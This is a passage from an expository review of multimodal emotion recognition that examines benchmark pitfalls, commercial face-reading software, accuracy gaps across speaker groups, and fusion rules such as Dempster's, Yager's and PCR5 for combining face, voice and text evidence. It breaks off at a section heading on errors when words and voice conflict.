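Seven of the eight models that Wu and colleagues tested both ways had higher average accuracy when they answered at once than in "reasoning mode". Despite its name, this mode is just a model's usual way of answering, and some models gave one-word replies in it too. The clearest evidence comes from models that did write at length. EmObserver averaged 643 words per answer and scored 40.2%, compared with 54.3% when it answered immediately. Part of that loss may not reflect worse emotion recognition. Its long answers scored 12% on humour and sarcasm,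 where guessing would score about 41%, which suggests that they often failed to end with a valid option.

Reordering the answer options shouldn't matter, but it can also lower accuracy. When Wu and colleagues moved the first option to the end of the list, Nano-EmoX's accuracy on speakers fell from 54.6% to 25.2% and OneEmo's average over all tasks fell from 55.3% to 49.9%. UEmo-D1, which was trained with shuffled options, stayed at 75.6%. A developer who relies on a model's published score but writes a different prompt may get very different accuracy.

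### Other datasets, noise and real users

In *Is multimodal conversational emotion recognition satisfactory?*, Tu, Jing and colleagues (2026) retested existing models for conversation, partly on scenarios new to the models. They identify the fixed speakers, topics and collections of current datasets as an obstacle to using the models elsewhere. Wu and colleagues cite this work when saying that small models built for one task often generalise poorly.

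A new dataset doesn't always lower the score. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues took models trained on podcasts and tested them on two acted collections. Their best model at that stage scored 0.609 on podcasts, 0.617 on IEMOCAP and 0.806 on the German collection EMO-DB. They suggest that acted emotions are easier to recognise because they are so typical. A high score on a new acted dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness. A product has to work in the opposite direction, from actors to ordinary speakers. Accuracy can collapse when the language changes and the system depends on words, as *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* found with a model trained on English reviews and tested on Spanish ones.

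Background noise alone lowers accuracy. With city sounds as loud as the speaker, the best podcast model's score fell from 0.609 to 0.546. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, added severe artificial noise to the audio features of systems that also used text. Their own system was 71.2% accurate, compared with 84.3% on clean IEMOCAP clips from new speakers. Comparable systems with a more common design were 45.3% accurate with the added noise.

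Tests on people who are using a machine for their own ends are rare. One of the closest, and one of the oldest, uses FAU-AIBO, the dataset of a 2009 competition. Researchers recorded German children talking to a robot dog that a hidden person controlled, and five experts labelled the speech. The children in the test set went to a different school from those in the training set. Larger models have brought almost no improvement on this test in 15 years. With five classes, where guessing scores 0.20, combining the top entries gave 0.440 in 2009. The best of the modern models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tuned reached 0.454, even though they chose its settings using the test results. With two classes, negative or not, the figures were 0.712 and 0.717.

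Newer competitions about conversation aren't necessarily closer to real use. *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026) is meant to test whether dialogue systems can follow a user's emotions over three to five turns, but its organisers used a language model to help write the conversations and hired professional actors to record them.

### Commercial face-reading software

Companies sell software that scores emotions from video, and researchers have compared several of these products with human judges. The independent studies described here date from around 2015 to 2020, so current versions may perform differently.

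Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, tested version 7 of FaceReader, from the Dutch company Noldus. It correctly classified 80% of standardised expressions of the six basic emotions. Its scores for individual facial movements agreed only moderately with those of human FACS coders. Lewinski (2015), in *Automated facial coding software outperforms people in recognizing neutral faces as neutral*, used 100 typical front-facing photographs of neutral faces. The software classified 90% of them as neutral, while people recognised 59%. Lewinski suggests that people may treat a slight smile as the normal state of a face, and so perceive an emotion when the smile is missing.

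Both tests used clear images of standard expressions, which software handles well. Kulke, Feyerabend and Schacht (2020), in *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG*, compared a competing product, Affectiva's Affdex, with electrodes that recorded activity in the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Both methods detected happy and angry faces better than chance, but the 20 participants imitated the expressions on request.

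Performance also depends on the emotion. In *Human Observers and Automated Assessment of Dynamic Emotional Facial Expressions*, software classified moving faces better when they showed happiness, disgust or surprise than when they showed sadness, anger or fear. An assistant that has to notice a dissatisfied user needs to recognize the emotions on which the software did worse.

*Viewing Natural vs. Urban Images and Emotional Facial Expressions* summarises a study of a software product called FACET, in which the faces combined a smile with eyes that didn't look happy. Human observers who used action units were better than the software at telling these faces from fully happy ones. The study concluded that FACET was valid for typical expressions but not reliable enough for blended ones. This is the most relevant result for the tight smile in the train example, because a polite smile over irritation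 is also a blended expression.

A better design gives people and software the same clips, both posed and spontaneous. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* used this design on nine posed and five spontaneous collections. But the spontaneous expressions were still recorded in laboratories, where people watched videos or did tasks chosen to provoke an emotion. In homes and cars, the light is worse and people turn away from the camera.

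### Differences between speakers and between groups

Average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for some users. If a system is right 70% of the time for nine users in ten and 40% for the tenth, its overall accuracy is still 67%.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculated each speaker's score separately and measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\text{average difference between two speakers' scores}}{2 \times \text{average score}}.$$

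The inequality measure is 0 if the system works equally well for everyone. Averaged over the models that beat chance, it was 0.329 on MSP-Podcast, so two speakers picked at random differed by about two thirds of the average score. Some of this difference is luck, because a speaker with only a few clips can easily get a very high or very low score. More accurate models tended to be somewhat fairer (a correlation of −0.34 between score and inequality), but this didn't hold for the recordings of children.

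Recent studies find gender gaps that vary in direction and size. In *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) modelled how speakers' demographic attributes relate to a classifier's errors. They found signs of gender bias in two widely used pretrained speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, after training them on acted clips from CREMA-D. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compared speech language models across languages, with sound alone and with sound plus text. Adding text often raised accuracy, but it narrowed the gender gap in some models and widened it in others. A model could also narrow the gap in one language and widen it in another, so a developer releasing a product in Japan can't rely on a fairness test in English.

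Speech emotion systems make errors related to age, and most datasets also lack older speakers. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only five of 92 speech emotion datasets included people over 65. Datasets without these speakers can't be used to measure how much worse a system performs for them.

Much of the evidence on accent and disability comes from speech recognition, not emotion recognition. *CO-VADA* (2025) reviews studies in which speech systems performed worse for some accents and dialects, for children and elderly people, and for people with speech disorders such as dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow. Speech recognition errors can affect emotion estimates because text classifiers depend on the transcript. Dysarthria also changes rhythm and loudness, which voice classifiers use as signs of arousal. The size of the resulting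 error in emotion recognition has to be measured separately.

Researchers can measure a gap in accuracy between groups only if the dataset records who belongs to which group. According to Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, the speaker information in the 2025 challenge data consists of identities and genders. Entrants could therefore compare results for men and women, but not by ethnicity, accent, disability or neurodivergence (autism, for example). A system's rank in that competition doesn't show how well it works for any of these groups.

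Testing on a dataset with complete records can still miss bias in the labels. Suppose raters regularly mistake an autistic speaker's flat intonation for boredom. A classifier that makes the same mistake will be marked correct each time, and its measured accuracy may be as high for autistic speakers as for everyone else. Researchers would need to ask the speakers what they felt to find this error.

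### Tests against people's own reports

The scores given so far for faces, voices and speakers measure how well a system matches a dataset's labels, not what people felt. The labels in RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE are the emotions that actors had to perform, while those in MSP-Podcast, MELD and IEMOCAP are the emotions that raters perceived. Splitting the data by speaker or switching between these datasets makes a test harder, but the labels still don't record felt emotion.

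Some tests do use self-reports, including the monologues of El-Tawil and colleagues and the webcam study by Choi and colleagues. *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026) adds a Japanese dataset in which people describe their own emotional state in free text at every turn of a dialogue. The descriptions a system has to reproduce are much closer to felt emotion than labels decided by a vote among strangers, although they have the usual limits of self-report.

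A small study of children suggests that software's scores of facial expressions may match feelings in one group but not in another. In *Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children*, researchers showed a comedy clip to children about three years after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and scored their faces with FaceReader. The correlation between reported happiness and happy expressions was 0.98 among children without trauma and −0.27 among 25 children who had experienced trauma.

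The first figure deserves little trust, because its reported p-value of 0.017 doesn't fit the reported sample of nine children without trauma. A correlation that strong would give a p-value of about 0.017 with four children, and far below 0.001 with nine. The result for the trauma-exposed children is less fragile, and it shows no sign that their smiles varied with how happy they said they were. Comparing the software with human raters could not have revealed this, because the raters would have been judging the same smiles.

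## How the channels are combined into one estimate

When the user with the wrong train ticket says "great, that's just perfect", the assistant may have three separate estimates: a mildly happy face, a voice that could be irritated and a very positive transcript. Fusion combines them into one. Grzeczkowicz and colleagues point out that a system could instead keep all three and choose its reaction from the combination, but they fuse them because rules for a single emotion are simpler to write. With seven possible emotions in each channel, the rules would otherwise have to cover 343 combinations.

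### Joining features and averaging verdicts

Early fusion joins the features of all channels before classification. In Usama and Jung's experiments, for example, a speech model outputs 1,024 numbers for the voice and a text model outputs 768 for the words, so an early-fusion classifier receives a single list of 1,792. It can learn that positive words in a flat voice often mean sarcasm, if the training clips contain enough examples. But it needs the full list every time. If the microphone fails, the developer has to fill the gap, for instance with zeros, which may never have appeared in the training data. The classifier also processes noisy features from one channel together with clean features from the others.

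Differences in timing between the channels may also make the combined estimate worse. When Tellamekala, Amiriparian and colleagues (2024) joined face and voice features frame by frame in *COLD Fusion*, the result on both of their datasets was worse than using the better single channel alone. They suspect the two channels were out of step, since an emotion doesn't always show in the face and voice at the same moment.

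Late fusion lets each channel's classifier reach its own verdict and then averages the probabilities:

$$p_k = w_{\text{face}}\,p_k^{\text{face}} + w_{\text{voice}}\,p_k^{\text{voice}} + w_{\text{text}}\,p_k^{\text{text}},$$

where the weights $w$ add up to one. A missing channel is easy to handle, because the developer can drop it and rescale the other weights. A noisy channel is harder, because fixed weights give it the same influence as on a clean recording. Contradictions disappear in the average. If the face indicates 80% happy and 20% angry and the voice indicates the reverse, the average is 50% each, exactly as if neither channel had found any evidence. And since no classifier receives both the words and the tone, late fusion can't learn what a mismatch between them means.

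Neither early nor late fusion is clearly more accurate. On IEMOCAP, Usama and Jung got 76.4% with early fusion and 78.1% with late fusion. *A Trustworthy Method for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.1% for each on a collection of music videos.

### Attention and language models

Attention computes new weights for every clip. The network gives each channel a relevance score and applies softmax to the scores. If the voice scores 2 and the text scores 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. Many systems do this for each word and each short stretch of sound.

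This should help with noise, because the network can learn to give a poor recording less weight. But the weights always add up to 100%, and Usama and Jung argue that noisy features can get a large share just because their values are large. Missing features again need a substitute, such as zeros. When channels contradict each other, attention may give most of the weight to one of them, and the weights don't show whether the others indicated a different emotion or merely contained little information.

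A multimodal language model applies attention to all the channels as one sequence, so a missing channel only shortens the sequence. Tokens from a noisy recording enter it like any others, with no separate number to mark them as unreliable. When channels contradict each other, the model can also use earlier turns, such as the request for a Friday train, which the other methods usually can't do, but in practice many of these models rely mostly on the words.

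A combination of small models can be more accurate than one large model. Grzeczkowicz and colleagues compared their three-channel system with Emotion-LLaMA on CREMA-D, a set of acted clips that neither system had been trained on. Their system was more accurate, although it had about 225 million parameters and Emotion-LLaMA had roughly six billion. It also took 0.13 seconds per clip instead of 1.3. However, the actors in CREMA-D speak sentences with neutral wording, so a language model gets little benefit from its main strength, interpreting words.

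### Beliefs with a share of "don't know"

Evidence-based fusion gives each channel a way to abstain. Instead of dividing 100% among the emotions, a channel reports a belief $b_k$ for each emotion $k$ and a share $u$ for "don't know", which together add up to one. In Usama and Jung's system, the last layer of each channel's classifier outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is never negative. With $K$ emotions on the list,

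$$S = K + \sum_k e_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Suppose there are four emotions, and the voice supplies eight units of evidence for happy and none for the rest. Then $S$ is 12, the belief in happy is 0.67 and "don't know" is 0.33. To get ordinary probabilities, the system divides "don't know" equally among the emotions, which gives happy $0.67 + 0.33/4 = 0.75$. A channel with no evidence has a "don't know" of 1, so each emotion gets a probability of 0.25. A softmax classifier can also output 0.25 for each emotion, but that output could result from evenly balanced evidence or from a lack of evidence, for example because the camera is covered.

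The system combines two channels with Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. With $f_k$ and $v_k$ for the beliefs of the face and the voice, and $u_f$ and $u_v$ for their shares of "don't know", the conflict $c$ is the sum of the products of beliefs in different emotions:

$$c = \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,v_j.$$

The fused belief in each emotion and the fused "don't know" are then

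$$b_k = \frac{f_k v_k + f_k u_v + v_k u_f}{1-c}, \qquad u = \frac{u_f\,u_v}{1-c}.$$

An emotion gains support when both channels favour it, or when one favours it and the other is uncertain. The rule discards combinations in which the channels favour different emotions, then divides by $1-c$ so that the remaining values add up to 1. For a missing channel, every belief is 0 and the uncertainty is 1, so the formulas return the other channel's estimate unchanged.

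Here is a direct contradiction between two fairly confident channels:

| | Happy | Angry | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Voice | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fused | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The conflict is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.50$. For happy, the numerator is $0.07 + 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.23$, and dividing by 0.50 gives 0.46. Angry also gets 0.46. "Don't know" gets $0.04/0.50 = 0.08$.

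An even split is a sensible result, but "don't know" has fallen from 0.20 to 0.08 even though the channels strongly disagree. However strong the conflict, the fused "don't know" share can't exceed the smaller of the two channels' shares, because $1-c$ is never smaller than the larger one. "Don't know" measures how little evidence there is, and two contradictory channels still supply plenty. A system has to report $c$ separately, or an assistant that checks only "don't know" will treat the contradiction as a well-supported estimate.

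A third channel can make even the split between happy and angry disappear. Suppose the transcript of "great, that's just perfect" gives happy 0.8, angry 0 and "don't know" 0.2. Adding it to the fused estimate raises happy to 0.83, lowers angry to 0.15 and leaves "don't know" at 0.03, so the irritated user now looks clearly happy. The only sign of the error is the conflict between the channels, here 0.38, which Usama and Jung average over all pairs when there are more than two channels.

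### Zadeh's objection to Dempster's rule

*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, the rule's best-known critic, illustrates the problem with two doctors and three diagnoses. The same problem can arise with emotions. Suppose the face gives happy 0.9 and surprised 0.1, the voice gives angry 0.9 and surprised 0.1, and neither assigns anything to "don't know". The conflict is 0.99. The channels agree only on surprised, with a product of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and dividing this by $1 - 0.99$ gives 1, which means complete certainty in an emotion that scored only 0.1 in each channel.

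One defence of Dempster's rule is that its result follows from its inputs. A belief of zero, with nothing assigned to "don't know", means that the emotion is impossible, so if the face rules out anger and the voice rules out happiness, only surprise is left. Usama and Jung prove that when "don't know" shrinks to zero, the rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule, provided that all emotions are equally likely beforehand, each channel's probabilities are accurate, and the channels are independent once the emotion is known.

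The combination rule assumes that the channels provide independent evidence, and this assumption is its weak point in emotion recognition. If a voice classifier has learned to use the speaker's words, it shares evidence with the text classifier. Suppose both give happy 0.6 and "don't know" 0.4 because of the word "perfect". The rule raises the belief in happy to 0.84, although the second channel has added nothing new. Usama and Jung found only modest correlations between the calibration errors of voice and text, from 0.08 for neutral clips to 0.28 for angry ones. That may be partly because they did not fine-tune their pretrained speech model, and Wagner and colleagues had found that models that have not been fine-tuned make little use of the wording.

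Other replies change the rule. The mathematician Ronald Yager assigned the conflicting belief to "don't know". Philippe Smets left out the division by $1-c$ and allowed for the possibility that the right answer isn't on the list, as *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains. His rule would suit a list that lacks "frustrated". *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* sets out another family of rules, which return each piece of conflict to the emotions that caused it, in proportion to the beliefs behind them. Usama and Jung tested one of these rules, PCR5. The results for Yager's rule in Zadeh's example come from *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, and the other results follow from the definitions.

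| Rule | Face happy, voice angry (the worked example) | Zadeh's example |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | happy 0.46, angry 0.46, don't know 0.08 | surprised 1 |
| Yager | happy 0.23, angry 0.23, don't know 0.54 | surprised 0.01, don't know 0.99 |
| PCR5 | happy 0.48, angry 0.48, don't know 0.04 | happy 0.486, angry 0.486, surprised 0.028 |

Of the three rules, only Yager's has a "don't know" value that would alert an assistant to the contradiction. PCR5 avoids the absurd result in Zadeh's example, but in the worked example it hides the conflict even more than Dempster's rule does.

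In 2005, Rolf Haenni replied that the fault lay in how Zadeh had set up the problem. One of his solutions allows more than one hypothesis to be true. *Zadeh Example*, an R Project tutorial that draws on this reply, calculates odds of 50 to 1 against the diagnosis that Dempster's rule had made certain. *DSmT*, a paper that promotes rival rules, objects that this solves a different problem, since Zadeh's diagnoses were mutually exclusive. Haenni's version is arguably more realistic for emotions, because a person can be amused and irritated at once.

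Usama and Jung prevent any channel from being completely certain by capping its evidence at 1,000 units. With three emotions, "don't know" is then at least 3/1,003, and they prove that $1-c$ never reaches zero. This makes the calculation stable, but it doesn't prevent the odd result. If the face has 900 units for happy and 100 for surprised, and the voice has 900 for angry and 100 for surprised, surprised still gets 0.66 and the other two get 0.17 each. In practice, Usama and Jung observed about 100 units per channel. With 100 units split in the same proportions, happy and angry get 0.38 each and surprised gets 0.23. Their system therefore avoids Zadeh's result mainly because it normally produces a modest amount of evidence, and the cap contributes little.

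Many defenders of Dempster's rule advise checking the amount of conflict before trusting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues in reply that no theory sets in advance how much conflict is too much. A developer can still look for a threshold in test data, as Usama and Jung do to choose clips for human review. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) repeats the complaint that normalisation hides conflict, and recommends a different theory that keeps it visible.

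### Other ways to judge a channel's reliability

Usama and Jung train the evidence layers and the fusion together, so each channel can learn when to supply less evidence. They also penalise wrong answers given with low conflict. Grzeczkowicz and colleagues use the same rule without this training. They take the scores before softmax from three ready-made classifiers, subtract the lowest score in any channel so that none is negative, and use the results as the evidence. A developer can therefore replace one classifier without retraining the others.

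However, the classifiers were not trained to produce scores that measure evidence. Suppose the face classifier scores happy, neutral and angry at 2, 1 and 0, and the voice classifier scores them at 12, 11 and 10. Softmax converts both sets of scores to the same probabilities. But after the subtraction, the face classifier has three units of evidence and a "don't know" of 0.50, while the voice classifier has 33 units and a "don't know" of 0.08. The voice classifier looks far more certain only because each of its scores is 10 points higher.

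COLD Fusion, an earlier method, estimates reliability differently. For each channel, the network outputs a summary of the clip and a variance that measures how uncertain the summary is. Training raises the variance when the channel's own prediction is far from the label, and also ranks the channels by their errors. When the network combines the channels, it gives less weight to those with high variance. It recalculates the weights as the clip goes on, so the face can count for less while a hand covers it and for more again afterwards.

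*AV-FLARE* (Jemmali, Nfissi and colleagues, 2026) checks reliability earlier, before the network analyses how the face and voice change over time. It scores the reliability of each feature in each frame and multiplies the feature by its score. The score combines the output of a small network, which learns which changes between frames help to recognise the emotion, with that of a statistical model, which gives low scores to unusual changes. Noise causes unusual changes, but a sudden laugh might too. The transcript guides how the face and voice are combined but gets no reliability score, so the design does not protect against a misleading transcript.

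### Gains in accuracy

Each of these methods improved on the alternative that its developers chose, but the tests differ too much for a ranking.

| Method | Test | Alternative | With the method | Noise or missing channels tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Jung | IEMOCAP, new speakers | 80.3% (attention) | 84.3% | Both |
| Xue and colleagues | Music videos | 78.1% (early or late fusion) | 81.3% | – |
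| Grzeczkowicz and colleagues | Five datasets | An earlier fusion method | Higher accuracy on four of the five | Neither |
| Tellamekala and colleagues | Valence and arousal, two datasets | Best ordinary fusion | About 6% higher CCC (relative) | Noise (face masks) |
| Jemmali and colleagues | IEMOCAP, random split | 72.8% (no reliability scores) | 81.6% | Neither |

Jemmali and colleagues report 90.81% accuracy, up from 86.40%, but these figures average four separate yes-or-no tasks, such as angry or not angry. An angry clip that the system labels happy still counts as correct in the tasks for sad and neutral. The table instead gives the share of clips labelled with the right emotion, calculated from the published averages. Macro-F1 rose from 73.1% to 81.7%. The gain is large, but the random split puts the test speakers in the training data too, so the 81.6% of clips the system labels correctly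 isn't comparable with Usama and Jung's 84.3%.

Grzeczkowicz and colleagues also report a more lenient score that counts "neutral" as correct for every clip, reasoning that a neutral reaction rarely does harm. A system that always answered "neutral" would therefore score 100%. Their system scores at least 71% on every dataset and usually about 90%.

Usama and Jung's experiments best show where the improvement comes from. With attention as the fusion method, replacing softmax outputs with beliefs and a "don't know" value raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.1%. Then replacing attention with Dempster's rule raised it to 84.3%. The choice of combination rule mattered about as much, since PCR5 reached 83.6% and Yager's rule 82.1%. Applying Dempster's rule to ordinary softmax probabilities gave only 78.8%, so the rule isn't much use without a meaningful "don't know" value.

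Gains from combining channels may be smaller outside acted recordings. Tellamekala and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no significant improvement for spontaneous emotions. On the YouTube monologues of CMU-MOSEI, with all three channels and six emotions, Usama and Jung's system reached 54.8%, 1.7 points more than the best competitor. The labels in Xue and colleagues' test describe the mood of a music video, not the emotion of a person, so the test is only indirect evidence about users.

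### Noise and missing channels

The differences between fusion methods are much larger when a channel fails. Usama and Jung added random noise to the voice features of IEMOCAP clips, then removed the voice or the text altogether:

| Condition | Attention | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clean voice and text | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Voice with moderate noise | 68.2% | 80.4% |
| Voice with severe noise | 45.3% | 71.2% |
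| No voice | 56.4% | 71.2% |
| No text | 48.2% | 65.3% |

The attention system was less accurate with a very noisy voice than with no voice. With Dempster's rule, accuracy was the same in both cases, as it should be if the system ignores the useless voice and relies on the text. The average "don't know" value also rose, from 0.14 with both channels to 0.39 without the voice and 0.47 without the text, so an assistant could use it to detect that there was less evidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attention system, which received zeros for missing features. Developers can prepare such a system for gaps by removing channels at random during training.

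Some of Usama and Jung's figures are hard to reconcile. They report the same accuracies on IEMOCAP and on KEMDy20, a Korean dataset, for both text alone (71.2%) and voice alone (65.3%), which would be a remarkable coincidence. They write that every combination rule received identical beliefs, which should produce the same conflict under Dempster's rule and Yager's, but they report average conflicts of 0.126 and 0.182. For one sarcastic clip, they give a conflict of 0.62 and a fused "don't know" of 0.24. Their formulas allow a "don't know" of at most 0.12 at that level of conflict, because two channels can only conflict so strongly if both are confident. The size of the advantage remains uncertain until another team repeats the experiments.

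A test with face masks by Tellamekala and colleagues supports the general result. They digitally added masks to half of the video frames, and none of the systems had been trained on masked faces. COLD Fusion's lead over the best ordinary fusion method grew from about 6% to about 17%, because its score fell less. The weight given to the face dropped while the mask was on and recovered when it came off.

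Both tests use damage that is fairly easy to recognise, because random noise doesn't resemble speech and a mask hides the mouth completely. But if the microphone picks up a cheerful person in the next room instead of the user, the sound is clear, and the voice classifier may supply plenty of evidence for the wrong person's emotion. No fusion rule can then give the voice less weight for poor quality, and the error will show up, if at all, as a conflict with the face or the words.

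## Why the channels disagree, and what models do when they conflict

A conflict between channels may reflect something about the user or only a fault in the system. When a user says "great, that's just perfect" sarcastically, the words can suggest happiness while the tone suggests irritation. The same conflict can appear when the system picks up a cheerful voice from the next room while the user is irritated. An assistant that detects a conflict still has to work out its cause.

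### Where conflicts come from

People can have two feelings at once; a smoker may want to quit and also dread it. *CALM-AH* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry for detecting ambivalence (conflicting attitudes to the same decision) and hesitancy in interview videos. A speaker might sound sure but pause a lot and look uncomfortable, or use uncertain words with an almost motionless face. On people who weren't in the training data, the basic system reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.38 for always answering that the speaker is ambivalent or hesitant.

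People also mask what they feel. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man whose wife has amnesia and no longer recognises him. He keeps his voice calm, but his face looks sad. Polite words can also hide a feeling. *Calibrating Multimodal Consensus for Emotion Recognition* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses a Chinese clip in which someone says "Zhang Yang, thank you." On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), raters gave the words 1.0, the voice 0.2, the face −1.0 and the whole clip −0.6. An existing model that received all three channels estimated 0.13, which is slightly positive, although raters judged the clip negative overall.

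With sarcasm, the speaker usually wants the listener to notice the conflict. In one clip from *Words Speak Louder?* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a speaker uses the positive words "there's no place I would rather be than here" to complain about being there.

Channels can also differ without contradicting each other when one of them carries little information. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) quotes the line "Oh, that's so Monica" from the sitcom *Friends*. The words could be affectionate or mocking, and only the voice shows which. If a text classifier labels the line "neutral" and a voice classifier labels it "happy", both may be right about their own channel.

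Liang and colleagues call information redundant if each channel gives it separately, unique if only one channel does, and synergistic if it appears only when both channels are combined. The Monica line has unique information in the voice. Sarcasm is often synergistic, since neither positive words nor a flat tone is enough to identify it.

Timing can also create conflicts. When Larsen and colleagues classified faces frame by frame, the predicted emotion often changed mid-utterance, and the classifier's confidence was lower around the change. If a smile fades just as the voice turns sharp, a system that gives each channel one label per utterance may record a happy face and an angry voice, even though the two agreed at every moment.

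Other conflicts have nothing to do with the person's emotions. The transcript may be wrong, the face may be out of view or the microphone may pick up someone else, so CALM-AH's developers warn against treating every disagreement between channels as ambivalence. The classifiers may also make errors, and these can be large enough to outweigh the other causes.

### Three classifiers that almost never agree

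Larsen and colleagues also compared the outputs of their ready-made text, voice and face classifiers on IEMOCAP. The three classifiers predicted the same emotion for only 4.18% of the utterances and three different emotions for 54%. Larsen and colleagues conclude that each channel carries its own emotional signals. That is probably not the whole explanation, because it would mean that these actors' words, voice and face fit together in only one utterance out of 24.

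Weak classifiers would produce similar numbers even if the channels never conflicted. Suppose three classifiers each pick at random from seven equally likely emotions. The chances that they all agree and that they all differ are

$$P(\text{all agree}) = \frac{1}{7} \times \frac{1}{7} = 2\%, \qquad P(\text{all differ}) = \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{7} = 61\%.$$

The observed 4% and 54% aren't far from this.

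The classifiers' scores support the same conclusion. Their weighted F1 was 0.37 for text, 0.33 for voice and 0.40 for the face. If we treat F1 as a rough estimate of accuracy and assume the classifiers' errors are independent, all three would be right on $0.37 \times 0.33 \times 0.40 = 4.9\%$ of utterances. That is more than the share on which they agreed, whether right or wrong.

Much of the weakness probably comes from mismatched training, since each classifier came from a different developer and was trained on different data. The voice classifier had no "disgust" label, so it could never match the other two on that emotion. On the same utterances, the text classifier often output "neutral" while the voice classifier tended to output sadness or anger. These differences create conflicts whatever the speaker does. A fairer test would be to train all three classifiers on the same clips with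 the same labels, then count the remaining disagreements.

Agreement between the channels doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In one example, an actor said "It's a nice day. Why are we arguing?" calmly and with an exaggerated smile. All three classifiers labelled the utterance happy, but the raters had labelled it angry or frustrated. An assistant that became cautious only when its channels disagreed would have been confident in this case.

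### Labels for one channel at a time

Measuring how often people's channels conflict requires human judgements of each channel on its own. Liang and colleagues compare two ways to collect them. In the first, different raters judge each channel and another group judges the whole clip, so no judgement of a single channel is influenced by the others. In the second, one rater judges a single channel, then receives the other and reports whether their answer changes. With the first method, differences between raters can be mistaken for differences between channels. The second avoids this by showing how the added channel affects the same person's judgement.

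The Chinese datasets CH-SIMS and CH-SIMS v2 have separate labels for words, voice and face, plus one for the whole clip. Wang and colleagues sorted the clips by these labels, and their counts give a rough estimate of how common clear conflicts are.

| Share of clips | CH-SIMS (2,281 clips) | CH-SIMS v2 (4,403 clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Words clearly misleading, voice or face right | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Words right, voice or face clearly misleading | 7.4% | 5.5% |

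Clear contradictions therefore occur in about one clip in seven or eight, much less than the 54% of utterances on which the three classifiers all differed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the clip labels only separate positive from negative, which leaves less room for disagreement than seven emotions do.

Replacing the raters with classifiers makes conflicts look more common. The English dataset CMU-MOSI has no separate labels for each channel, so Wang and colleagues trained a small model for each channel and used its predictions as labels. On the test clips, the voice and face models' predictions correlated only weakly with the overall labels (0.18 and 0.09). By these labels, the words were right and the voice or face was clearly misleading in 24% of clips, three to four times the share in the Chinese data. Some of the difference may come from the different kinds of video in the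 two datasets, but most of it probably comes from the models.

Human labels for individual channels are imperfect. For *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five students labelled 2,000 CMU-MOSI clips. They judged all the transcripts first, then all the sound recordings, then all the muted videos, so that they would not remember one channel of a clip while judging the next. They were told to judge the recordings by tone and not rely mainly on the wording, but a listener who understands "I loved it" can't completely ignore it. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54.

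### Measuring the distance between words and voice

Jing and Laban avoid separate labels by calculating how far apart the words and the voice are. For the words, they look up valence, arousal and dominance in a dictionary and average the values over the transcript. For the voice, they use a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on podcasts. With the three values for text and voice on scales from −1 to 1, the distance is

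$$d = \sqrt{(v_{\text{text}} - v_{\text{voice}})^2 + (a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{voice}})^2 + (d_{\text{text}} - d_{\text{voice}})^2}.$$

Suppose the words "great, that's just perfect" get a valence of 0.8, an arousal of 0.1 and a dominance of 0.4, and the flat voice speaking them gets −0.1, −0.3 and 0.0. The differences are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, so the Euclidean distance is 1.06.

To turn the distance into a probability, Jing and Laban assume that the distances in a dataset come from two overlapping bell curves, one for utterances whose channels match and one for those whose channels conflict. The incongruence score is the probability that an utterance belongs to the second curve:

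$$p = \frac{\pi_2\,N(d;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}{\pi_1\,N(d;\mu_1,\sigma_1) + \pi_2\,N(d;\mu_2,\sigma_2)},$$

where $N$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\pi$ is the share of utterances in each group. If the curves are equally large, with means of 0.5 and 1.0 and standard deviations of 0.2, a distance of 0.75 gives a score of 0.5. The sarcastic remark, at 1.06, gets 0.98.

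This calculation uses a dictionary that ignores grammar, so it still counts the "great" in "not great" as positive. Wagner and colleagues found that voice models of this kind also pick up the wording, so the calculation may understate the conflict in a sarcastic remark.

Even so, the score roughly follows human judgement. Two raters read and listened to 180 acted utterances from the eNTERFACE dataset and marked whether the words and voice matched. The score's correlation with their answers was 0.65, compared with 0.58 on 120 utterances from MELD and 0.62 on 120 from CMU-MOSEI. A much higher correlation is unlikely because the raters often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.46 on eNTERFACE).

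### Errors when words and voice conflict

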